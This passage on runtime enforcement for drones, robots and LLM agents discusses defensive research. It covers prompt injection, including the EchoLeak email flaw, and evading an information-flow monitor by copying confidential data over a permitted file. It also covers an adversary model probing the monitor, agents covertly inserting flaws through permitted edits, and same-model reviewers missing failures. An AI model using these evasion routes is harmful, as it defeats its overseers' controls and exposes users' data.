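For open ground, the engineers could combine a 5 m/s speed limit with a lidar guard that treats every unmapped object as a person. They could also use the camera network to steer around people before the guard has to act. They would still have to extend the guard's proof to moving obstacles and measure what the lidar reliably detects from the air. Where people work on scaffolding, the guard may not be able to tell them from the structure, so the operator should clear people from the scaffolding before each flight.

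## Enforcing constraints on agents built on language models

Unlike a moving vehicle, a software agent can be stopped immediately. If it proposes to delete a file, the enforcement layer can hold the request for a second or a day, and nothing happens in the meantime. Predicting what the action would do is harder, because the same command can be a harmless test or a disaster depending on which database receives it.

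### The tool call

A language model produces only text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it inside an ordinary program, called the harness, and giving the model descriptions of tools such as "run a database query" or "send an email". The model requests a tool by writing its name and arguments in an agreed format, which is known as a tool call. The harness then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished.

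A model's tool call changes nothing outside the conversation until the harness runs it. The call is also much easier to check than the reasoning behind it, because it consists of a tool's name and a few values. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore places permission gates just before the harness runs the call, alongside filters on what the agent reads and logs of what it does.

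A rule in the prompt, such as "never delete production data", makes a deletion less likely but does not stop the harness from running one. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to override such rules by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a crafted email expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

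Some defences against attacks hidden in retrieved content are meant to work within the prompt. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tested one that puts markers around the user's request to separate it from other text. The attacks succeeded between 40% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, with or without the markers.

Developers can also train a model to follow a rule. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, object that a rule stored in a model's parameters is hard to inspect, and that correcting it may require retraining the whole model. If the rule is in separate code, developers can correct it with a small update and withdraw the update if it causes problems. Developers also cannot count on finding a model's faults before release. Richard and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes.

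### A rule for deleting data

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its databases under the rule "no deletion in production without a named approval". Production is the live system that customers use, as opposed to the copies that staff use for testing. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for such rules, in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. The company's rule might look like this:

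```
rule @production_deletion
trigger run_sql
check
  is_production
  removes_data
  !has_named_approval
enforce
  stop
end
```

Whenever the agent tries to run a database statement, the monitor checks the three conditions ("!" means "not"). If all three hold, it stops the agent before the statement runs. As with constraint A, most of the work lies in defining the terms:

- `is_production` depends on the address of the server that would receive the statement, whatever the agent calls it.
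- `removes_data` is true for the commands that delete rows or whole tables, and for any statement that the monitor cannot classify.
- `has_named_approval` is true if the company's approval system holds an unexpired record with a person's name and this exact statement. The agent can read that system but cannot write to it.

A user asks the agent to remove accounts that nobody has used for three years. The agent might make these calls:

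| Proposed call | Production? | Removes data? | Approved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the unused accounts | Yes | No | No | Runs and returns 412 |
| Delete them from the test copy | No | Yes | No | Runs |
| Delete them from production | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Delete them from production, after Helen Marsh approves the statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |

The last two calls are identical. The model cannot get the blocked call permitted by rewording it or by claiming that somebody has approved it, because the monitor checks for approval in the approval system.

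The approval has to be specific. If Marsh's record said only "deletion approved", the agent could use it to delete a different table. Even the exact statement could match 40,000 accounts instead of 412 an hour later, if a faulty import resets the login dates. The record should therefore contain a maximum number of rows, which the monitor checks in the same database transaction as the deletion.

The weakest condition is `removes_data`. A statement that overwrites every customer's address with a blank destroys data without deleting a row, and a stored procedure may delete data under a name that doesn't suggest it. The company can deny the agent's database account permission to delete or overwrite anything in production, and have a broker carry out approved statements. The database then rejects any deletion the monitor fails to recognise.

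### Breaches made of permitted calls

The same agent may read customer records, because it answers questions about them, and may send email, because it arranges meetings. If it reads the records and then emails them to a stranger, a monitor that checks each call separately will allow both. The company needs a rule over the whole sequence. In the notation used for constraint A, it could be

G (reads confidential data → G not (emails an outsider))

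A rule might forbid an agent from ever emailing anyone outside the company after it has read any confidential records. To enforce this rule, a monitor has to store only whether the agent has read any. But the rule is easy to evade if the monitor's memory ends with the session. The agent could save the records in an ordinary file and send the file in a later session.

Information-flow control closes this gap by attaching a label to each piece of data and moving the label with the data. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, apply it to agents that run commands on a Linux computer. They rank confidentiality from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Each file has a label, and so does the agent's context, the text that the model has in front of it. Leaving aside the labels on folders, the main rules are:

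| Action | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a file | The context takes the file's label if that is higher |
| The agent writes to a file | The file takes the context's label if that is higher |
| A command copies one file over another | The second file takes the first one's label, and the context's label stays the same |
| A command uploads a file to an unapproved address | No change, but the monitor allows it only if the file and the context are both Public |

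In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, which the monitor allows. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report and repeats the same upload command. The monitor blocks it, because the report is now Sensitive. The monitor also blocks the upload if the agent copies the inventory through a temporary file first.

Under these rules, reading the customer records would raise the agent's context to Sensitive, and the monitor would block an email to a stranger even if the agent had paraphrased the records. But Tether, as tested, has no action that lowers the context's label again, so after reading one record, the agent could not send an outsider even a meeting invitation for the rest of that session. Anything the agent saved in its long-term memory would also have to carry the label.

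CaMeL, another system that tracks data, makes finer distinctions. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it expresses the agent's plan in a restricted form of Python and checks each tool call against the origin of the data in it. A company could use this to let the agent email an address that the user typed but not one that came from a web page. According to the same paper, Python's flexibility makes such plans difficult to analyse in advance and prevents strong guarantees about where data can flow. Sistla and colleagues add that such systems must know beforehand what each tool does. This is a reasonable requirement for a tool that sends emails, but not for one that runs whatever script it is given.

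Some sequence rules impose duties. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes contracts that combine an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about its behaviour. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent must issue refunds only within the authorised limit. A contract that requires a response to an event stays open until the response arrives.

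### Finding out what a command does

A three-word script can read a thousand files and contact a server, so Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the command's requests to the operating system. A proxy holds any outgoing network traffic. Tether translates the record into a short list of actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and the monitor checks them against the policy. If they all pass, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

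The translation is deliberately pessimistic. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats information as having passed from the first to the second. A search through every folder therefore counts as reading every secret file it opens, even if it finds nothing.

VeriGuard uses a language model to turn a plain-language request into a policy, written as a short Python program, and a list of constraints that the program must satisfy. The model can ask the user about ambiguities. VeriGuard then runs automatic tests and uses a program verifier to prove that the code satisfies the constraints. When the agent proposes an action, a language model extracts the relevant values from the agent's text and passes them to the verified program.

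### Rules that tolerate some failures

A company may want its support agent never to reveal card numbers and also to stay polite. A single leaked card number is a breach, but the agent can correct a curt reply in its next message. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, separates such "hard" and "soft" rules. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters p, δ and k if, in a session of given length,

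- it breaks no hard rule, with probability at least p, and
- whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, it recovers within k steps, also with probability at least p.

Bhardwaj also models drift, an agent's gradual departure from its intended behaviour. If behaviour drifts at a rate α and corrections pull it back at a rate γ, the average drift settles at α/γ, so doubling γ halves the average drift. The proof assumes that drift follows a random process in which the pull back grows in proportion to the drift.

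*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance layer for agents that control robots, where an action takes time and can go wrong after it has started. The layer checks each action beforehand, monitors it while it runs, and can interrupt it, start a recovery or hand control to a person.

### What the tests found

| System | Test | Violations prevented | Cost or remaining failures |
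|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, code agent | 750 requests for risky programs | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | Flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the category of side-channel flaws |
| AgentSpec, household robot | Tasks in ten hazard categories | No hazardous task completed, compared with up to 79% in a category before | Safe tasks completed fell from 59% to 54% |
| VeriGuard | Four kinds of attack on agents using four models | Successful attacks fell from 50–64% to 0% | Agents completed 57–85% of tasks, compared with 62–100% when nobody attacked |
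| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 1,980 sessions with seven models | 88–100% compliance with hard rules | Recovery from soft breaches ranged from 17% to 100% |
| Qin and colleagues' governance layer | 1,000 simulated robot trials | 96.2% of unauthorised actions intercepted | 22.2% of runs continued unsafely after conditions changed, compared with 100% without the layer |
| Tether | 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs | All 344 attacks blocked | 4.7% of harmless runs interrupted |

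The tests differ too much for a ranking, and several of the figures need interpreting. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs. It intercepted 333 of 422 programs, or 79%, but in two categories the agent's programs turned out not to contain the requested fault. Excluding those categories, it intercepted 333 of 364, or 91%. They wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the rules would probably catch fewer unfamiliar risks.

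No attack succeeded against VeriGuard, but none succeeded either when Miculicich and colleagues asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, so the result does not show that formal proof stops attacks. VeriGuard's agents did complete 13 to 23 percentage points more of their tasks than agents checked by the language model. In a separate test, VeriGuard had to decide which users could see which parts of ten patient databases. It made no mistakes, whereas a set of hand-coded rules was right 81% of the time.

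Tether provides the most direct comparison between a rule in code and the same rule in text. Sistla and colleagues gave their policy as text to Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second language model reviews the agent's commands. With the policy, the reviewer caught 89.2% of the attacks and interrupted 3.5% of the harmless runs. It could not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

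Tether blocked all 344 attacks, but by the 3/n rule its true miss rate could still be about 0.9%. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by trying drafts on benchmark runs, which may have inflated both of Tether's results. They counted only runs in which Tether could trace every action. This excludes database queries, which Tether can currently only block altogether, so it could not distinguish the company's harmless count of unused accounts from the deletion.

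Compliance of 88% would be unacceptable for the deletion rule. Bhardwaj's software evaluates the rules at each step and tries to correct soft breaches. Correction suits rules about politeness better than rules about irreversible actions.

### Responding to a blocked call

Enforcement also has to leave the agent able to do its work. Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses to a suspected attack, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

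| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action, which may include several tool calls | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

If nothing is blocked, an agent can ignore a request for a new plan, and some attacks got through this way. Blocking the action and also asking for a new plan, as Synergistic Simplex does for cars, worked best. The company should therefore replace `stop` in its rule with a response that blocks the deletion and tells the agent that it needs approval. The agent can then prepare the request for Marsh and carry on with other work.

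Checking a rule takes little time. AgentSpec's checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, in tasks that lasted 10 to 25 seconds, and Bhardwaj reports less than 10 milliseconds per action. VeriGuard has to call a language model to extract the values it checks, and Bhardwaj puts a typical model call at 100 to 2,000 milliseconds. Tether's tracing noticeably slowed the experiments, and Sistla and colleagues suggest using a faster tracing tool. When an action needs approval, the delay depends on how quickly the approver responds.

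### What is proved and what is measured

| System | What is proved | What remains to be measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Nothing | Whether the conditions recognise harmful actions |
| VeriGuard | The policy program satisfies its written constraints | Whether the constraints match what the user meant, and whether the model extracts the right values |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | Average drift settles at α/γ in the assumed model | Whether real agents drift in that way |
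| Qin and colleagues' governance layer | Every action passes through the layer | Whether the layer recognises an unauthorised action |
| Tether | Seven properties hold for any sequence of the actions it models | Whether it translates real commands into the right actions |

One of Tether's seven properties is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if the context contained none at the start. The proof of this property covers sequences of any length, which testing cannot do. The translation from commands to actions has no such proof, so Sistla and colleagues tested it with attacks. They generated scripts that moved data in many different ways and had another model try to get past the monitor. Early versions missed some routes, such as giving a file a second name. Over three versions, the share of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero.

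Bhardwaj also derived a guarantee for chains of agents by multiplying their reliabilities. If five agents each keep their contracts 95% of the time and each of the four handovers works 98% of the time, the whole chain works at least 71% of the time. The calculation assumes that one agent's failure does not make another's more likely, and Bhardwaj warned that this may not hold for agents built on the same model.

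Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the assumption that agents fail independently on 18,000 missions, each with two agents. When both agents used the same model and at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time. This matters most when one agent is supposed to check another. If a writer and a reviewer each failed on 10% of missions with that much overlap, both would fail on about 9.5% of missions, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. The reviewer would catch only about one in twenty of the writer's failures. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different company did not reduce it significantly further.

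### Vague goals, permitted harm and habitual approval

People give agents goals in ordinary language, but a monitor needs more exact rules. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to write rules for a household robot from short safety guidelines. Given a guideline against pouring liquids in ways that cause unsafe results, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Miculicich and colleagues say that a user must check VeriGuard's constraints by hand, since the proof is worthless if the model has misunderstood the request. The same problem arises with "Remove the accounts nobody uses", which the agent took to mean accounts without a login for three years. Some of those customers may still be paying by direct debit, in which case deleting their accounts would be a mistake even with Marsh's valid approval.

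An agent can also use a permitted action to do harm deliberately. A coding agent that is allowed to edit a program could insert a flaw in it without moving any confidential data or touching a protected file. Sistla and colleagues found that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other could be judged only by reading the content. They suggest adding a language model to classify such actions, but any guarantee would then depend on the model's accuracy.

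Human approval is the usual answer to both problems, but reviewers become less careful as requests accumulate. Suppose one run in a thousand is an attack and the monitor, like Tether, interrupts 4.7% of the harmless ones. The reviewer will see about 47 false alarms for each real attack, and will soon learn to approve requests without checking them. AgentSpec's test did not measure this effect, because its developers carefully examined each flagged program themselves and let 58 run as harmless. Richard and colleagues, who list human supervision among the eight testing assumptions that agents weaken, warn that an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight.

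The company can keep Marsh's approvals meaningful by asking for few of them. Reads and deletions in the test copy need none, and routine clean-ups could move the data to an archive for 30 days so that mistakes can be reversed. Each remaining request should show her the number of accounts, a sample of them and any that have made a payment in the past year. The monitor should draw this summary from the database, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

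## Checking the enforcement layer and arguing from it

An enforcement layer is also software, whether it brakes a drone or blocks a deletion. A fault in it can stay hidden until the layer has to act, so engineers have to look for faults beforehand and then explain to a reviewer why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Proving the monitor and the switch

Bloomfield and Rushby divide what engineers must show about critical software into three claims. For the drone's boundary monitor, engineers must show that the specification ("brake at distance D") keeps the drone in its airspace, that the code meets the specification, and that nothing else in the program does harm. The third claim matters because a programmer who needs one trigonometric function usually installs a whole library, which adds code the monitor doesn't need.

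The stopping-distance formula serves as the specification, and the code is short enough for a theorem prover to check against it for every possible input. For the switch, the engineers prove that only braking commands reach the motors when the monitor reports a violation, and that the planner's commands otherwise pass unchanged.

A proof about a design may not hold for the program that runs, because translating one into the other can introduce faults. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that addresses this problem for Copilot, a framework that generates monitors in C from a higher-level description. For each monitor, the tool produces a proof that the description and the compiled program give equivalent outputs for equivalent inputs, and that they either crash in the same circumstances or cannot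 crash. The proof does not establish that the description itself is correct, so if the description contains the wrong braking rate, the compiled monitor will use that rate too.

### Delays, faults and the edge of the safe set

The intervention distance of 30 metres allows for a delay of 0.3 seconds. The engineers might divide up that delay as follows:

| Source of delay | Longest time |
|---|---|
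| Age of the position reading, with ten readings a second | 0.10 s |
| Wait for the monitor's next cycle, with 20 cycles a second | 0.05 s |
| Calculation and switching | 0.02 s |
| Motor response | 0.10 s |
| Total | 0.27 s |

If one position reading goes missing, the previous one may be 0.2 seconds old when the monitor uses it. This raises the total delay to 0.37 seconds, and at full speed the drone flies about a metre further than the engineers allowed for. They can add that metre to the intervention distance or make the monitor brake whenever a reading is late.

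Timing the software in tests gives only the longest delay that occurred in those tests. For a short program without open-ended loops, engineers can also calculate the longest path through the code. They still have to measure the complete response on the drone. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends doing this under injected faults, including delayed commands, lost data packets, overheating, restricted motors and loss of power.

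To test the layer against a faulty planner, the engineers can replace the planner with a program written to misbehave. The program might command the drone to fly toward the boundary at full speed, repeat an old command or send nothing. The drone should stay inside its airspace every time.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, injected faults into learned controllers for simulated robot arms. For example, they swapped the roles of two objects in an instruction, or made one arm let go before the other was ready. They checked that each fault had taken effect, then judged safety separately from task success. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but breached a safety requirement. Even in simulation, they obtained valid evidence for only 63 of the 74 combinations of task, controller and fault they set out to test. Checking that a fault took effect also matters for the drone, because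 if an injected command never reaches the switch, a safe flight is no evidence that the switch works.

The fallback needs its own tests, starting from the edge of the safe set. In an ordinary test, the monitor steps in at 30 metres and the drone may have room to spare, so the engineers should delay the intervention so that braking takes effect 25.5 metres from the boundary at 15 m/s, 13 metres at 10 m/s and 5.5 metres at 5 m/s. The tests should include the lowest permitted battery charge and the strongest permitted tailwind. They should use an imaginary boundary over an empty field, where a failure is harmless. These flights are necessary even if the fallback passes in simulation, because the real drone may brake less well than the simulated one.

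Simulation can still find faults in the fallback's logic. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) describes tests of a controller that should release a parachute when the battery is critically low. A fuzzer, a program that generates many unusual inputs, varied the altitude, battery charge and controller thresholds. It found cases in which an altitude condition prevented the release even though the battery was critically low. A patched controller released the parachute in every case tested.

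### Looking for more than crashes

Software testers often look for crashes to detect faults, but a robot can exceed its speed limit without any program crashing. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, measured how much this method misses. They replayed recorded messages with altered values and checked safety invariants, which are properties that must always hold.

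One unmanned ground vehicle had a written safety specification, and only invariant checks revealed 22 of the 27 bugs found in it. In four open-source systems, where the invariants came from the documentation, only invariant checks revealed 9 of the 34 bugs. The two results are not strictly comparable because the bugs were counted differently, but in both cases tests that looked only for crashes would have missed a substantial share.

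Some of the faults were in the speed checks themselves. Several systems broke their limits after receiving a negative speed or the special value "not a number". A check that rejects only speeds above the limit lets both through, since −20 is below the limit and every comparison with "not a number" is false. The drone software ArduPilot could keep each component of its velocity within the limit while its overall speed exceeded it. If the inspection drone flew at 12 m/s north and 12 m/s east, its overall speed would be 17 m/s. It would need 28.8 metres to stop instead of 22.5, and the proof for constraint A would no longer apply.

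Developers do not always fix the faults they know about. Zizyte and colleagues reported that one robot's moving parts could collide with each other. Its developers left the fault in place, and it later damaged the end of the robot's arm beyond repair.

Some test tools have since adopted such checks. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, describes fuzzers that look for breaches of physical and task-specific rules as well as crashes. But *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) found that several fuzzers for ROS, a widely used framework for robot software, still relied on general checks for crashes, memory errors and badly coordinated processes. One newer tool can detect when a robot fails to stop at an obstacle, but someone must first write the rule by hand. The drone's engineers have already written the rule for constraint A, so they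 can score every test with it, provided an independent tracker supplies the distances.

### Safe-ROS: from hazard to robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, followed one requirement from a hazard to a working robot. Their four-wheeled robot inspects a nuclear waste store. Ordinary navigation software steers it using lidar, and a separate safety component can stop it.

| Step | Result |
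|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot hits an obstacle, causes damage and spreads radioactive material |
| Requirement | The robot must keep a safe distance from obstacles |
| Precise rule | If it detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately |
| Formula | G (too close → F stopped), where F means "eventually" |
| Monitor | A program with a single rule, which requests a stop when the smallest lidar reading is below 5 cm |
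| Switch | A program that forwards navigation commands, or sends zero speed after a stop request |
| Proof | A model checker explored every run of the one-rule program in a simplified environment; a theorem prover checked a model of the switch |
| Tests | A simulated waste store, then a laboratory with cones and barrels |

In the laboratory, the researchers moved obstacles, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected one within the limit. The paper does not report the number of trials, so the result cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

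The proof leaves out a good deal, including timing. The rule requires an immediate stop, but the model checker cannot handle explicit time limits, so a stop an hour later would satisfy the formula. Timing matters because the robot has only 5 cm in which to stop. If it brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, it can do so only from speeds below about 0.3 m/s.

"Stopped" in the formula is also only a belief that the program records right after requesting the stop, so the formula would hold even if the brakes had failed. The simplified environment printed in the paper supplies the belief "stopped" at random but shows no step that supplies "too close". If "too close" never arises, any program satisfies the formula, so a reviewer should ask to see a run in which "too close" does arise.

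A more practical weakness is that the switch resumes normal driving when stop requests end, even if they end because the safety component crashed or lost its connection. The theorem prover checked a model that does not include this behaviour. The drone's engineers avoided the problem by making the motor controllers start a descent when the monitor's heartbeat stops.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not account for perception errors, message delays or uncertainty in the motors and brakes. They also ran the safety component and the navigation software on the same computer, with the same lidar. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) defines a guard as separate from the robot's control system and sensors, and different in kind, so the prototype does not yet qualify. The prototype's main contribution is a chain that a reviewer can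 follow and question at each link. Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025) built a similar chain for an agricultural robot, from hazard analysis through a formal model of its safety controller to checks during operation.

### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

A proof that the monitor works can also reduce the testing needed to support a numerical claim. The method came out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

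Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such systems channels. They call an occasion on which the reactor needs to shut down a demand. Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reactor stays running when it should shut down only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Then

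probability that both fail ≤ p × q

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels is usually a mistake, because a demand that makes one fail is often hard for the other, as with cameras and lidar in poor visibility. Multiplying works here because imperfection is a permanent property of the simple channel and does not vary with the demand. Once p is known, learning that the simple channel has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that the complex channel will fail on a given demand.

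With p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 failure-free demands support p with 95% confidence, while testing alone would need 300,000 to support the bound. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because q is uncertain too. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for combining the two uncertainties, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessors are 95% confident in p and 90% confident in q, their doubts add to 15%, so they can be 85% confident in the product. Testing alone would need about 190,000 failure-free demands to support the same bound with 85% confidence.

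The bound rests on several assumptions. The tests must present demands in the same proportions as real operation, and the testers must recognise every failure. Both channels must also be working to the right safety requirement. If something could defeat both at once, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement, assessors have to add a probability C for it:

C + (1 − C) × p × q

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which doubles the total in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels then achieves little. If p and q were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

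Assessors have to judge q, the probability that the simple channel has a fault, from the specification, the proofs, the quality of the tools and the absence of failures in tests. Testers can count how often the complex channel fails, but they can't measure q this way because a particular simple channel either has a fault or does not. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests would disprove the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel.

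### A separate bound for false interventions

On the drone, only the monitor can intervene. Littlewood and Rushby adapt the bound to this arrangement by using failure rates. The rate of missed interventions is at most the planner's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures from shared causes.

A reliable planner does not protect against false interventions, because it cannot overrule the monitor. A monitor could be perfect at detecting real danger and still stop the drone every ten minutes. The rate of false interventions is at most the rate at which an imperfect monitor would intervene falsely, times the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, again plus a term for shared causes. If false interventions are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby would want a probability of imperfection as low as 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻³ if tests also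 show that an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene falsely.

On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 operating as American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented the reset.

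In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost engine power because the tanks feeding the engines had run low, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device could detect the low level, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel-control computers had failed. The designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, according to Littlewood and Rushby, who would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. That could have revealed the problem earlier in the flight with little risk of false alarms.

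### An assurance case for constraint A

The drone's engineers can now put their evidence into an assurance case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a pattern for the top of such a case. The pattern starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, and divides this into claims about operation inside and outside the conditions the developers have defined. It does not specify how safe is sufficient, so the company has to propose a figure and defend it.

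Suppose it proposes that the drone will leave its permitted airspace on no more than two flights in 100,000. The top of the case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The stored boundary is the right one | The operator checked it that day against official airspace data and with the hospital |
| The monitor intervenes in time | Proof of the code; calculated and measured delays |
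| Braking then keeps the drone inside | Proof of the stopping distance; flights from the edge of the safe set |
| No command bypasses the enforcement layer | Design review; fault injection |
| Without the layer, the planner would leave the airspace on at most 1 flight in 1,000 | 3,000 representative test flights on which the planner never needed correction |
| The layer has at most a 1% chance of containing a dangerous fault | Judgement based on the proofs, the tests and an independent review |
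| Shared causes defeat both on at most 1 flight in 100,000 | Separate processor, power regulator and receiver; records of position errors |
| The drone stays safe outside its approved conditions | It refuses to take off in winds above 8 m/s, and lands if the wind rises |

Independent failures of the planner and the enforcement layer contribute one flight in 100,000 (10⁻³ × 10⁻²), and shared causes contribute another one in 100,000. The company should argue separately that false stops are rare enough.

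Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of templates for such arguments, recommend attacking a case with "defeaters". These are reasons to think a claim is false or to doubt that the evidence supports it.

A helipad missing from the airspace data is a defeater for the claim about the boundary, even if the monitor is proved correct. The company can reduce the risk of such an omission by having someone who did not prepare the map walk round the site, but it should not describe two in 100,000 as the risk of a collision.

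A reviewer could also object that the engineers chose 1% because it gives the answer they wanted. The engineers can respond by showing the results for other values. If the chance of a dangerous fault is 10%, the total rises to 11 flights in 100,000. If the company can't accept that rate, it needs better evidence about the layer.

The argument also weakens when the company updates the planner. The constraint's record allows the update without a new approval because the enforcement layer works with any planner. But the numerical claim is based on 3,000 flights by the old planner. Without evidence about the new one, the company would have to assume that it heads for the boundary on every flight, and could then claim no better than about one breach in 100 flights. The proof of the layer remains valid, but the company can't quote the old figure until it has evidence that the new planner is no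 worse.

The strongest objection is that a single cause can make both satellite receivers wrong. Beside a tall building, where this drone works, both can be off by more than 2.5 metres, and the inertial sensor may not detect an error that builds up slowly. To show by testing alone that this happens on at most one flight in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 flights without such an error. If it has only its 3,000 test flights, it can claim only one in 1,000. The case then supports a breach rate of about one in 1,000, which is no better than the figure for the planner without an enforcement layer.

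The company could collect more evidence without flying by leaving receivers beside buildings for several months and recording their errors. It could also widen the margin from 3 metres to 10, so that only an error of more than 9.5 metres could cause a breach. The drone would then be unable to inspect anything in the outermost 10 metres of its airspace.

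## Operating, changing and retiring the system

The assurance case for constraint A predicts how the drone will behave in service. Once customers are flying it, the company can compare the prediction with real flights, provided each drone records enough about them.

### What to record at each intervention

A log entry should allow someone who was not there to work out what the enforcement layer did and whether it needed to. For constraint A, an entry might contain:

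| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| State | 29.8 m from the boundary, flying towards it at 15 m/s; wind 6 m/s |
| Proposed action | The planner's intended path for the next five seconds: straight on at 15 m/s |
| Rule | Constraint A; monitor version 2.1; that morning's airspace map |
| Response | Braked to a hover; the brakes took hold after 0.2 s |
| Outcome | Stopped 4.3 m inside the boundary; the planner got control back after 40 s |

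Developers can easily forget to record the proposed action, because the command never reached the motors. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the planner would have turned back by itself, which would make the intervention false.

The operator also has to count the encounters in which nothing went wrong. When the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated how Waymo's driverless taxis behaved near school buses, it asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it also asked for the exact software version, time and place of each incident, when the car had requested remote help, whether it was inside its operational design domain, and whether any part was degraded. An operator that does not record this information at the time may be unable to reconstruct it later.

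### Reading the intervention rate

In this example, which uses invented figures, the company's drones make 10,000 flights a quarter. An intervention was "needed" if the planner's intended path crossed the boundary. The company finds missed interventions by replaying every flight against official airspace data and a position record that the monitor does not use.

| Situation | Approaches to the boundary | Interventions | Needed | Missed |
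|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal quarter | 2,000 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Worse planner | 2,000 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| New sites with tighter airspace | 4,000 | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Faulty monitor | 2,000 | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| Blind monitor | 2,000 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Interventions double in three of these situations, so the total alone is not enough to identify the cause. The worse planner makes ten times as many real errors over the same number of approaches. At the new sites, the drones approach the boundary twice as often, and 2% of approaches still end in an intervention. The faulty monitor has a noisy position sensor, which raises false interventions from 38 to 78 while the planner performs as before.

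The blind monitor produces the fewest interventions and the only breaches. If its map places the boundary 20 metres too far out, a drone can cross the real boundary without a breach appearing in its log. A manager who sees only that interventions have fallen may credit the planning team. Because a better planner could also reduce interventions, the company has to test the monitor separately. Once a week, someone could fly a drone at full speed towards an imaginary boundary over an empty field. This would reveal whether the monitor had stopped working, but the company would still need the replay to detect a wrong map.

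A small change in the number of interventions may be due to chance. A fleet that averages 40 interventions a quarter will have 50 or more in about one quarter in 14, even if the underlying rate stays the same.

### Safety performance indicators

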